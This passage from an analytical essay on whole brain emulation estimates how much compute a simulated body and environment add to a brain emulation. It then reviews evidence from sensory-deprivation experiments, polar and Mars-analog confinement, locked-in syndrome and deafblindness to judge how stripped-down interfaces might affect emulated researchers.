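FLOP/s are an imperfect guide to what an operator pays, because different chips do different work well, so it helps to count processors too. NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), a datasheet for a data-centre graphics card, lists a peak rate of 120 TFLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic. If the software achieves half of that, as McGuigan assumed, an interface of 500 TFLOP/s needs nine cards. Added to the 20,000 processors in the memo's central estimate, they would make up about 0.045% of the total.

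In 2006, McGuigan expected a machine able to pass the graphics test to cost about $500 million. Nine of today's cards would match that machine's peak arithmetic, but fewer may be enough because each card also has separate circuits for tracing rays of light. NVIDIA rates these circuits at 355 TFLOP/s on the server card. Their operations aren't directly comparable with ordinary arithmetic, but they are the kind that realistic lighting needs most.

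The processors that emulate the brain might also be able to run the interface, because the operator needs enough of them to meet the brain's memory requirements, and that leaves them with spare computing time. At human speed, updating the neurons would occupy them for about 11 of every 100 microseconds. Exchanging signals would take some of the remaining time, but even a small part of the idle time would be more than the interface needs. AI chips aren't built for graphics, so an operator might still prefer to buy graphics cards.

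The interface takes up little memory. The geometry of McGuigan's Parthenon took up about a gigabyte, roughly a millionth of what a brain emulation needs. Even the terabytes of artwork that one of Hanson's critics imagined would take up about a thousandth of that amount, and most of it could stay in cheaper storage until someone viewed it.

Hardware trends also favour keeping the interface, because processing power has grown faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer built about 20 years later. El Capitan has around 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. If that pattern continued for another 20 years, and memory was the limit on running a brain, its interface would become about 80 times cheaper relative to the brain itself. Operators might spend the savings on richer worlds, but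 they would have even less reason to strip down the existing ones.

### Distilled emulations

The body and world take up a larger share of the total compute when the brain needs less and they don't. This could happen with a distilled emulation, a model trained to imitate a full emulation using less compute, without simulating every neuron. Nobody has made one, so we don't know how much compute it would need.

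The closest estimate is of the compute needed to match a human brain's performance on tasks, rather than to emulate a particular person. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough for this, given the right software, though anything from 10^13 to 10^17 seemed plausible. Carlsmith assumed that the machine would have all the memory and fast connections it needed. A model that also had to remember one person's childhood and react as that person would might need more compute.

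Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain is too wide to show whether the same interface would take most of the total compute or almost none. Its share would be 98% for a brain at 10^13 FLOP/s, 33% at 10^15 and 0.5% at 10^17.

In the middle case, the body and world take up a larger share of the hardware when it is counted in chips. A distilled emulation would probably be an ordinary neural network, so it could use the circuits that AI chips have for multiplying large blocks of numbers, which a simulation of separate neurons can't. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a cluster of 100,000 H100s imply a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At half that speed, two chips would run the distilled brain, and the nine graphics cards for its body and world would make up about four-fifths of the hardware. If all chips are treated as equal, 20,000 of them could run about 1,800 distilled researchers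 with convincing surroundings, or 10,000 with none.

An operator tempted to strip the interface down to bare text could save most of the money without going that far, since one graphics card can already render a reasonable virtual office. The engineers would also choose what kind of input the model takes. A distilled emulation might accept a short description of the room instead of the light reaching each part of the retina, and then both the brain and the world would take less compute to simulate.

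Training limits how far the interface can be stripped down. If the full emulation lived in an office while engineers recorded it, the distilled one would have learned how that person behaves in an office. Bare text would be unlike anything in its training, so its answers might drift away from the person's. To train it for bare text, the engineers would have to record the full emulation living on bare text, which would take all the compute the full emulation needs and expose it to whatever effects isolation has.

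The memo's author guesses that imitating a person for a few seconds would take fairly little compute, but doubts that anyone could soon capture how the person's beliefs change over months or years. Capturing those changes might require running the full emulation for years to produce the training data. The first useful distilled emulations may therefore suit short jobs, for which the surroundings matter least. Nobody knows whether such a model would experience its surroundings.

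### Leaving out parts of the brain

An operator could also save money by simulating less of the brain. A researcher who only reads and writes text seems to have little use for the regions that handle smell or control the legs.

Trimming the brain simulation could save much more than trimming the room. Suppose an operator could do without 30% of the brain's computing and memory, an arbitrary figure. That would free 6,000 of the 20,000 processors, while the whole interface uses only nine cards. The interface share would rise only from 0.08% to 0.12%.

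But the researcher needs many of these regions to do research. Without visual cortex they couldn't read, however good the simulated eyes were, and without motor cortex they couldn't type. The operator would have to put meaning directly into the remaining regions and read the answers out of them, which nobody knows how to do. Sensory regions also receive signals from the regions they send signals to, and people probably use these sensory regions when they picture a graph or silently rehearse an argument. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons, so a brain missing 30% of them wouldn't qualify.

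Replacing a brain region is more promising than deleting it. Engineers could record every signal entering and leaving the visual cortex of a full emulation, then train a small network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If it worked, the researcher would still be able to see. The memo suggests that this training could take fairly little compute if the brain divides cleanly into regions, which is uncertain. Replacement would reduce the compute needed for the brain without changing the researcher's simulated surroundings, so an operator who wants to save money would do better to try it before simplifying those surroundings.

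### Whether a quiet room makes the brain cheaper

Dull surroundings might save money indirectly. Sensory neurons might fire less often when there is nothing to see or feel, and an event-driven program does less work when there are fewer spikes.

By the memo's figures, quieting the sensory regions would save little computing. At an average of one spike a second, the synapses take about 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s and the neurons about 3×10^17, so synapses account for only about 5% of the brain's computing, or about 14% with the extra overhead that the memo allows for. The neurons take as much computing when they are quiet, because the program has to update their voltages whether or not they fire. If sensory regions held 30% of the synapses and their activity fell by half, the total would drop by roughly 1 to 2%.

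Even a quieter brain would need the same number of processors, because that number depends on memory, and every synapse stays in memory whether or not it is used. The processors the operator rents would only sit idle for slightly longer. The brain might not go quiet anyway, since some regions of the cortex are more active at rest than during tasks.

Different hardware could change this a little. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain-inspired chips that work only when spikes arrive, such as those in Intel's Hala Point system, which has 128 billion synapses. Fewer spikes should at least reduce the electricity these chips use. But holding all the synapses of a human brain would still take more than 1,300 Hala Point systems, even if the emulated person had little to look at.

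Pausing the researcher between messages would still save far more computing time than dimming the lights, even counting the time needed to swap one brain for another. If each processor can move 10 gigabytes a second, emptying its 80 gigabytes of memory takes eight seconds and loading another brain takes eight more, so a pause of a few minutes would easily justify the swap.

### Running faster or slower

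An emulated person running at twice human speed sees twice as many frames per second of outside time, and the brain model performs twice as many operations. If only the number of operations mattered, the interface would take the same share of the computation at every speed. For slow emulations, Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly divide the computation needed for the environment by the same factor as the speed.

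*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's argument that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing but the same memory, because the brain has the same contents at any speed. Slowing an emulation therefore stops saving money once memory makes up most of the cost. Using the prices of ordinary memory and storage, Hanson put that point between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. In the memo's design, the synapses must be stored in expensive memory attached to the processors, so memory already makes up most of the brain's cost at human speed.

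The interface's share therefore grows when such an emulation speeds up. At the memo's limit of five times human speed, the brain would need no new hardware, but the interface would need five times as much, or 45 graphics cards. Its share would rise to only about 0.2%.

As the emulation speeds up, the brain simulation would also reach its limit before the simulated room does. At five times human speed, the brain simulation has to finish a step every 20 microseconds, while touch needs an update every 200 microseconds and vision needs a new frame about every seven milliseconds. A distilled brain might run much faster, but graphics could then limit its speed, since the computer can't finish a frame until it has the eyes' new position.

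### Connecting the nerves

The estimates of several hundred TFLOP/s cover running an interface that already works. They leave out the work of first connecting it to a particular brain, which may be their largest omission.

The simulation has to convert simulated light into the signals that one person's visual system expects. The retina does part of that processing, and a brain scan wouldn't include the retina unless technicians scanned the eyes as well. Each nerve fibre from the skin also has to carry signals from the right spot. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the brain lays out many senses and movements as maps, with neighbouring neurons serving neighbouring parts of the body, which gives engineers a starting point. They also point to existing tools such as OpenSim, which models muscles and skeletons, and the physics engine MuJoCo. But researchers don't yet routinely connect brain models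 to bodies, and Eon Systems had to set some of its virtual fly's connections by hand.

A flexible brain could fix small mistakes by learning, but this might take months, and the brain has to run the whole time. Running the memo's brain for three months costs as much as running the interface for 300 years. If an operator saved money on the body but made the learning take even one day longer, it would take more than three years to recover the cost of that day.

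Copying reduces this problem, because the operator can save a person who has learned to use the body and start every later copy from there, so each scientist has to learn this only once. If the brain model can't form long-term memories, like the two in the 2025 report, the engineers would have to get the connections nearly right before starting the emulation, which would take skilled people rather than more processors.

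### Whether embodiment has hidden costs

Some consciousness researchers argue that calculations like these underestimate the resources needed to have a body. Computer scientists usually count the steps in a program, which these researchers say ignores the physical work of carrying them out. Their example is a flat machine in which every part is wired to every other part. Six parts need 15 wires, which cross at 15 points. Seven parts need 21 wires, with 35 crossings, and 20 parts need 190 wires, with 4,845 crossings. If messages have to take turns at the crossings, then as parts are added, the waiting soon takes longer than the computing. A real robot must also react in time, combine signals from its sensors, stay cool and withstand wear.

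Some of these costs disappear in a simulation. A virtual hand doesn't overheat or need new bearings. The computer that simulates it needs cooling and repairs, but so do the thousands of processors that run the brain. These expenses raise the total cost without changing the interface's share of it.

Moving data does add to the cost, mostly within the brain. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant, who said that estimates often overlook the brain's internal communication and that networking equipment costs about $10 for each gigabit per second. At that price, the link between brain and body would cost only $1,600, because ten million nerve signals, updated a thousand times a second at 16 bits each, come to 160 gigabits a second. Carrying signals between neurons across the brain's 170 trillion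 synapses is much harder. Including communication in the estimate should therefore make the interface a smaller part of the total.

The estimate for the interface can still be wrong in other ways, so it makes sense to try a deliberately wasteful one:

- Updating the muscles a thousand times a second instead of 30 raises the body to about 3,300 TFLOP/s.
- Two complete pictures, one for each eye, at McGuigan's higher figure take about 2,070.
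- Solving the equations for all the air in a 50-cubic-metre office takes 100.

The interface total is about 5.5×10^15 FLOP/s, eleven times the earlier estimate. If the brain takes 6×10^17 FLOP/s, the interface accounts for 0.9% of their combined compute. To reach 10%, the interface would have to take more than 130 times the earlier estimate while the brain's compute stayed the same.

The same critics also suspect that experience depends on the shape of the brain's electromagnetic fields, which a digital computer wouldn't reproduce. If so, an emulation might feel nothing, whatever its simulated surroundings, and an operator who tried to solve the problem by simulating the fields would need more compute for the brain.

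Many scientists do experiments, and a virtual laboratory that gave correct results could take more compute than the emulated scientist using it. Simulating matter atom by atom takes so much compute that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, even high-performance computers usually simulate only billionths of a second, and at most a few millionths. An emulated chemist would therefore need a real laboratory with robots or human assistants, and would have to wait for real reactions. Mathematicians, programmers and most AI researchers would need only a virtual desk and a fast connection to other computers.

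## What sensory restriction and long confinement do to people

Because the interface would be such a small part of the cost, an operator who strips it down loses money if the researcher's work gets even slightly worse. Nobody can measure that loss in an emulation, but researchers have studied living people in monotonous or featureless surroundings. Psychologists have shut volunteers in dark or featureless rooms for hours or days, which is the closer match to having no surroundings at all. Space agencies and polar institutes have followed crews who worked in small, monotonous places for a year or more, which is closer to the time an emulated researcher might spend with a stripped-down interface.

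### The McGill cubicles

The sensory deprivation experiments began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, under the psychologist Donald Hebb. According to *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), a review of the field's first two decades, Hebb's group wanted to understand brainwashing, a worry during the Korean War, and why people's attention lapses during dull tasks such as watching a radar screen.

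Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small soundproofed cubicle. The students wore frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They heard only a steady hum, and got up only to eat or use the toilet.

Many of the students hallucinated. By Zubek's account, about two-thirds of the McGill subjects saw lights or geometric patterns, and the other third saw whole scenes. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes one student who saw a giant set of false teeth float down a river on a raft. Some students stayed for six days, but others quit after one despite the pay. After the students came out, walls seemed to bulge and faces looked distorted, usually for about half an hour but for up to a day after the longest stays. The students also did worse on mental tests,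 their brain waves slowed, and propaganda influenced them more easily.

For a researcher, the students' trouble concentrating matters more than their visions. Bexton and colleagues reported that some students had planned to go over their studies or work on a problem, but they couldn't concentrate for long and drifted into daydreams. This counts against the idea that absorbing work would protect an emulated researcher from dull surroundings. However, the students had no books, no paper and nobody waiting for an answer, and most people would struggle to do research that way even in a pleasant room.

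A 1957 article in *Scientific American* said that prolonged monotony had "definitely deleterious effects". *Sensory Deprivation*, an early psychiatric review, concluded that a stable mind clearly depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world.

### What other laboratories could repeat

John Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba ran some of the longest experiments. From 1959, it kept volunteers alone in a chamber for one to 14 days. Staff passed food and tests through a double hatch in the floor, so they never had to meet the volunteers.

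Zubek distinguishes two methods. In sensory deprivation, the experimenter removes as much stimulation as possible by using a dark, silent room. In perceptual deprivation, the method used at McGill, light and sound stay at ordinary levels but carry no pattern.

Later studies didn't reproduce the strange after-effects reported at McGill. Manitoba volunteers saw no bulging walls after 14 days of perceptual deprivation, or after seven days without any communication. Laboratories in several countries also found no such effects after stays of three hours to a week. Zubek suspected that an unusual mix of procedure, personality and motivation had produced the McGill reports, but doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

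The slowing of the brain waves did reappear. In a 1963 paper in *Science*, the Manitoba group reported that it grew worse over 14 days and that the recordings were still abnormal about a week after release. Another of the group's papers that year reported that several short exercise sessions a day prevented much of the mental decline during a week of perceptual deprivation. Lying still may therefore have caused much of the harm, and an emulated researcher with a body that can walk around a plain room would avoid that part.

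The best-controlled evidence comes from the US Army. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) recruited 401 soldiers as volunteers and randomly chose 176 of them to spend four days alone in dark, quiet cubicles. Another 176 lived almost normally on the base. The isolated men had nothing to attend to except meaningful sounds in four short listening tests.

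More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early, although the army had screened them for physical and psychiatric problems. All of them found the experience unpleasant. They were bored and restless, lost track of time, and had trouble telling sleep from waking. Compared with the controls, they did worse on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including a test that required them to keep listening for a signal.

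The men isolated for four days often reported visions too, but the control soldiers reported equally frequent and vivid ones after only a few minutes in a dark room. So a short time in darkness seems to be enough to make people see things, which the McGill team had treated as an effect of long monotony.

The decline on complex tasks should worry an operator, because research is a complex task. It's hard to estimate how large the decline would be in someone's actual work, since the tests had to be short and the men had to take them by listening. The improvement on simple tasks might be useful to an operator who wanted a person to check long logs for errors, though AI would presumably do that more cheaply.

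The isolated men also wanted to hear meaningful information, even when it contradicted their beliefs, and meaningless noise annoyed them more than it annoyed the controls. This gives some support to a text interface, which would provide meaningful information.

Samson (1966) noted that strong stimulation without any pattern seemed to affect people more drastically than darkness and silence did, except in severe procedures such as immersion in water. One explanation Samson offered is that sensory cells fire more spontaneously when nothing reaches them. An emulation would have only the spontaneous firing that its operator simulated. Setting every unused sensory input to zero would therefore leave it with less sensory activity than any experimenter has achieved, while setting those inputs to a high constant level might resemble the fan noise in the McGill experiments. Random background firing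 at a natural rate would take very little computing and seems the safer choice.

### The panic button

In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested whether people had symptoms of sensory deprivation because they expected to have them. They put 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room that did not restrict their senses. Each man spent four hours there with a chair, a desk, food, water and some optional arithmetic.

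In an experiment with twenty men, staff in white coats took a medical history from ten of them, asked them to sign a release form, and showed them a tray of emergency drugs and a button to press if they couldn't bear being in the room. The other ten were told they were control subjects before they went into the same room. The men who had seen the button did worse on 13 of 14 measures of symptoms and test performance.

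Orne and Scheibe showed that a frightening introduction can produce "deprivation" symptoms by itself. They didn't show that it had produced all the symptoms at McGill, and their experiment lasted four hours, much less than the four days at McGill. The Manitoba brain-wave changes would be especially hard to explain by a wish to please the experimenter.

More recent experiments suggest that some of the perceptual effects are real. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment in which people reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes in a deprivation chamber. The researchers had given them a panic button, so Orne and Scheibe's objection still applies. But *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (2015) found evidence that perception itself changes, not just people's readiness to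 report oddities. The best predictor of these experiences was how prone a person already was to hallucinations in daily life.

Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 36 people, half of them prone to hallucinations, in normal conditions, in a secluded office, and without light or sound. In the office, the condition relevant to emulations, both groups had slightly more perceptual distortions than at the start and slightly less capacity for pleasure. Both effects grew when the researchers removed light and sound. The sessions were short, so longer isolation could have larger effects.

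A newly started emulation that is first shown a list of psychiatric warnings might develop symptoms that a calmer introduction would have avoided. But some of the warnings would be true, and an honest operator couldn't leave those out.

### Rest instead of deprivation

From the 1970s Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, further changed the field's view by arguing that a short period of low stimulation was usually harmless and often pleasant, and that the early laboratories had made it frightening. He and his colleagues renamed the method "restricted environmental stimulation", or REST, and used it as a treatment, for example to help people stop smoking.

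In one version of sensory restriction, a person spends about 24 hours on a bed in a dark, quiet room, with food, water and a toilet within reach. In the other, which people now pay for, the person floats for about an hour in warm, very salty water. The early immersion experiments were much harsher. By Zubek's account, people lay under water in a blackout mask and were told not to move, and nobody lasted more than about eight hours.

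Views of sensory deprivation changed for reasons besides the data. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that research on it fell sharply from the mid-1970s, perhaps partly because the public learned how much of it the military funded. Few laboratories have since repeated the earlier stays of one or two weeks, so the reassuring results mostly concern short restriction, and the worrying results on longer restriction are old.

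The effects that hold up are less dramatic than the McGill story, but they still matter for research. People in the dark start to hallucinate quite quickly. After some days they become bored and restless and find complex thinking harder. These effects can occur without permanent damage, and Suedfeld's work gives good reason to think that a healthy volunteer can spend a day this way without harm. Sandberg and Bostrom's warning that deprivation impairs intellect within days is therefore reasonable for conditions like those in the McGill cubicles, but it has little bearing on an office.

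### Winter in Antarctica

Polar crews live with monotony for much longer, but they have work and company. The study that drew the most attention followed nine people through a 14-month expedition at Germany's Neumayer III station. Alexander Stahn and colleagues published it in 2019 as a letter in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the limbic, a medical news site, they could scan the brains of only eight of the nine. They compared those eight with matched people who had stayed at home.

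The scans showed that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in forming memories, had shrunk. Live Science's *Lonely Antarctic Expeditions Shrink People's Brains* gives the loss as about 4% to 10%, and *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, gives 7.2%. The crew also had less BDNF, a protein that helps neurons grow and survive. Crew members who lost more volume did worse on tests of spatial processing and selective attention. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain*, Stahn urges caution because there were so few participants.

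A larger 2025 study scanned the brains of 25 people from two crews who spent an average of 12.7 months at Concordia, a French-Italian station deep in the Antarctic interior (Horvath, 2025, *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*). Several brain areas were smaller straight after the winter, but most of the changes had reversed about half a year later. The Week's *Brain scans reveal changes due to exposure to extreme conditions* (2025) also reports that the team found less white matter overall, and less grey matter in regions that help with memory, language and spatial awareness. The losses were smaller in people who slept better.

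Smaller brain regions don't necessarily mean worse thinking. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* found no detectable decline in a winter crew, although it had no control group and no tests from before the expedition. *Exercise in Isolation* found no significant change either. Scores tended to rise by about a third, which the researchers attributed to practice, and that improvement could easily hide a small loss. They also acknowledge that their tests covered only fairly basic skills. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists who winter in Antarctica have worse ideas, which is what an operator would want to know.

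Besides isolation, these crews endure months of darkness, extreme cold and the knowledge that no rescue can reach them, and those at high stations breathe thin air. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history*, which discusses the Neumayer results, lists environmental deprivation among several stressors whose effects the scans can't separate. An operator could spare an emulated researcher most of these stressors at no extra cost. A brain model with a fixed set of neurons also couldn't shrink, though it might still react to the stress hormones behind the shrinkage if the body simulation supplied them.

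### Seventeen months in a simulated spacecraft

Confinement studies on Earth remove the cold and most of the danger. The longest is Mars-500, in which six men lived in a 550-cubic-metre set of modules in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Basner, Dinges and colleagues tested the men's mood and alertness every week and recorded their movements throughout (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). The men maintained the modules, exercised and worked on 91 scientific experiments. Their messages to the controllers were delayed for most of the mission.

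All six finished, and on average they were in good spirits. But the average conceals large differences between them:

- One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. They reached a mild or moderate level in eight of the 74 weeks.
- Another developed insomnia that got steadily worse. He slept about six and a half hours a day and made 64% of the crew's lapses on the alertness test.
- Two others drifted away from the crew's schedule. One took long naps, and the other lived on a day of about 25 hours. These two were asleep while the rest were awake, or the reverse, for a fifth of the mission.
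- The remaining two showed no disturbance of any kind.

The crew may have reported better moods than they felt. Before the mission, they filled in a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to present themselves in a good light. The man who reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the other five scored between 56 and 81. Basner and colleagues accept that he may simply have been the most honest. An operator who asks emulated researchers whether they are content would face the same problem.

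The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. This counts against the worry that small teams in small rooms will turn on each other, but suggests they may clash with the people outside who set their tasks and answer late. The men also rated their workload about a quarter lower after the first few months and became less active. Absorbing work protects people from dull surroundings only if it keeps coming, and even the mission's 91 experiments didn't provide a steady supply.

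Basner and colleagues found that the men's reactions appeared early and stayed much the same, so a trial far shorter than 520 days might identify who will cope. An operator could run each candidate for a few simulated months and then copy one who did well. But a project with only three suitable scientists might find that none of them coped as well as the two untroubled men.

Mars-500 had only six men, too few to show how common each reaction would be, and no comparison group living in a more interesting place. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that stress levels and sleep didn't change in an earlier 105-day pilot. But brain scans after the 520 days showed small changes in white matter, which *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* links to the cramped space and lack of variety.

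NASA's version is CHAPEA, in which four people live for 378 days in a 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres in Houston. The first crew finished in July 2024. The second came out on 31 October 2026, after a year of growing crops and exchanging delayed messages with NASA (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). This crew had no windows, no outside sounds and no live calls with their families (Loggins, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, 2026).

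Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, called it "a hell of a year". The second crew still had two weeks of evaluations ahead when they emerged, so the only result so far is that four people could complete the mission. Counting the first crew and Mars-500, 14 people have spent more than a year in a sealed habitat with work, colleagues and delayed messages, and none left early.

### How far the findings carry over to an emulation

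Each study corresponds roughly to one of the interfaces an operator could choose, though always with differences.

| Study | Nearest interface | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| McGill and Manitoba cubicles | Text-only interface while no text is arriving | A real body, meals, nothing to do |
| Myers and colleagues' dark cubicles | Text-only interface while no text is arriving | A real body, four days at most |
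| Orne and Scheibe's lit room | Text link | Four hours, no messages |
| Daniel and colleagues' secluded office | Text link | A short session, no research to do |
| Mars-500 and CHAPEA | Virtual office with colleagues | Real food, touch and exercise |
| Antarctic winters | Between a virtual office and a convincing world | Cold, darkness, danger, real landscape |

Evidence from confined crews is most useful for judging the virtual office. The selected crew of Mars-500 worked for 17 months in a few windowless modules, so a plain simulated office with colleagues probably wouldn't drive most researchers mad. But although the modules had little variety, everything in them felt, smelled and sounded normal. No crew has lived for a year in a place where coffee had no taste and tables felt slightly wrong.

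None of this research covers a text-only interface. Zubek points out that even in the strictest deprivation, people could hear themselves breathe and feel the mattress under them. Their brains also received the usual signals from the heart, lungs and gut. But they had no steady supply of difficult and interesting text, which the emulated researcher would have. The cubicles were therefore gentler than a text-only interface in one way and harsher in another, and there is no sensible way to add up the two differences. People with paralysis or deafblindness and people who spend their days in headsets are closer to the emulated researcher's situation in some respects, because they live or work with few channels to the world.

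A closer test could be run now, with volunteers lying in a dark, quiet room for a week, perceiving nothing but white words on a black screen and working on problems from their own field. A second group could do the same work in a plain office, and judges who didn't know which group was which could grade the results. This would cost far less than any emulation. Because the volunteers would still have their bodies, a good result wouldn't show that the body is dispensable, but a bad one would be a strong argument against the text-only design.

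The studies were also much shorter than the confinement an emulated researcher might face. The Manitoba subjects spent two weeks in the chamber, and ten subjective years would be seven times as long as Mars-500. People might adapt over such periods or slowly get worse. Both happened in Mars-500, where some of the crew settled into a steady routine while one man's insomnia worsened month after month.

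The volunteers also knew they could leave. More than a third of the soldiers did so within four days, so the results for the full stay describe only the people who could stand it. An emulated researcher with no way out might find the same room much worse. An operator could reduce this difference quite cheaply by letting the researcher pause the simulation or ask for richer surroundings.

Short-lived copies avoid most of these problems. A copy that works for eight hours is confined for less time than Suedfeld's volunteers spent in the dark, so even a bare room would probably do little harm to its work.

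## How people live and work through narrow channels

Volunteers leave an isolation chamber after days or weeks, and crews come home after a year or so. Other people live for decades with very limited ways to perceive or act, and some of them hold demanding jobs. None of them lives exactly as an emulated researcher would, but each group's situation partly resembles that of a researcher whose only contact is text.

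Input is everything a person perceives, and output is everything they can do or say. Someone who is paralysed and talks by blinking has very little output, but can still watch a film, recognise a friend's voice and usually feel a blanket. Someone who is deaf and blind has lost most of their input, but can still walk, cook and hug a friend. A text-only interface would narrow both for an emulated researcher, while a text link to the outside world would narrow only their contact with it.

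The evidence is much more encouraging for narrow output than for narrow input. Anyone who treats the two as equivalent will probably be too optimistic about bare text.

### Living with almost no way to act

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. It leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. People with the classic form communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. With good care, people with the syndrome can live for decades.

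Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association for *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*. Each person rated their life on a scale from −5, their worst period ever, to +5, their best period before the illness. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) rated their lives at zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 among these 47 and −4 among the other 18.

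Those figures cover only 65 of the 168 people invited, because 77 did not reply and 26 left out answers that the researchers needed. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the people who finished, and Bruno and colleagues suspect that the people who never replied may have had the worst lives. If every missing person was unhappy, only 28% of those invited were happy. The true figure is probably well above that, but it could be well below 72%. The respondents also needed a helper to pass on their answers, which may have discouraged complaints.

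People who had been locked in for longer were more often happy, perhaps because they had adapted or because the unhappiest had died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed the same people over six years, which helps to separate the two explanations. Of the 39 they surveyed in both 2007 and 2013, nearly 75% had a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a later review. How disabled they were at the start didn't predict how they felt at the end. The comparison leaves out anyone who died in between.

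Patients with locked-in syndrome report a better quality of life than their carers and relatives assume, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023). This is a reason to distrust arguments about emulations that rest on how someone imagines life with a stripped-down interface would feel.

The French survey is less reassuring about work, since only 21% of respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Many could also do more than "locked-in" suggests, as 55% had regained some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs. Those who hadn't regained any speech were more likely to be unhappy. A survey of 65 people can't show that being unable to speak caused the unhappiness, but it probably contributed.

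Locked-in people can also still feel physical pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people reported pain, and most of those 25 hadn't told clinical staff about it. Saying anything takes them a lot of effort, which may be why. An operator could leave chronic pain out of an emulation, but an emulated researcher could still be miserable, and an operator who receives only research notes could easily miss it.

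### A full-time job through a brain implant

A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, has kept a full-time job with the help of a brain implant. He can move his eyes and, slightly, his neck, and very few people can understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of his life with the implant.

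Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model turns the sounds into likely words on a screen. He can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements. He averages 56 words a minute with the implant, up from six or seven when he used a head-controlled mouse or an interpreter who knew him well.

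He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. Once his carers could set it up without help, he used it on 364 of 397 days. He produced about 1.96 million words. At 56 words a minute, that would take about 580 hours, or 15% of the time the system was running, so the output channel was idle most of the time even though he had a job, a family and a lot of conversation. A text link would probably also be fast enough for an emulated researcher who could type at an ordinary speed, at least for sending.

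Accuracy might be more of a problem for an operator who reads answers directly from the brain model instead of simulating hands and a keyboard. The man rated 53% of his sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. The errors can be fluent. One sentence he rated only mostly correct was about someone creating a video game for killer whales. A friend would notice that and ask again, but a fluent error in a technical argument might go unnoticed.

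Card and colleagues studied a single participant, who chose how much to use the system, and they didn't systematically measure fatigue. Most importantly, he sees and hears normally, browses the internet and joins video calls. He and the locked-in people in the French surveys show that a mind can stay well with very little means of acting, but not that it could do so with very little to perceive.

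### Living with little to see or hear

People count as deafblind when they have lost so much sight and hearing that neither sense can make up for the other. Many still have some sight, some hearing, or both. The most common genetic cause is Usher syndrome. People with type 1 are born with severe or profound hearing loss and start to lose their sight in childhood.

Deafblind people have worse mental health than average. *Health, work, social trust, and financial situation in persons with Usher syndrome*, a Swedish study, cites earlier research in which people with Usher type 1 had significantly poorer physical and psychological health than a reference group. Fatigue and loss of confidence were major problems for them. Older people who lose both sight and hearing also seem more prone to depression. In *Mental health and dual sensory loss in older adults*, Heine and Browning (2014) found seven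 studies of depression in this group and concluded that the two were significantly linked. They found no studies of anxiety.

These figures don't show that a shortage of sights and sounds causes the distress. *Participation experiences of people with deafblindness or dual sensory loss*, another review, describes people who feel unsafe inside and outside their homes, depend on others, and worry about the future. Many of those troubles come from living in a world built for people who can see and hear. An emulated researcher wouldn't have to cross traffic or fear strangers.

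Emulated researchers might still be lonely, though. The same review reports that people who become deafblind later in life can usually do more for themselves than those born deafblind, but are more isolated and more likely to feel lonely. They have lost roles they used to have. A sighted, hearing scientist who woke up with only a text interface would resemble them, except that the loss would be sudden.

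Some deafblind people work. *Health, work, social trust, and financial situation in persons with Usher syndrome* included 47 Swedes of working age with Usher type 1, 23 of whom had jobs. But this is only weak evidence about research work in particular, and many of the 47 probably still had some useful vision.

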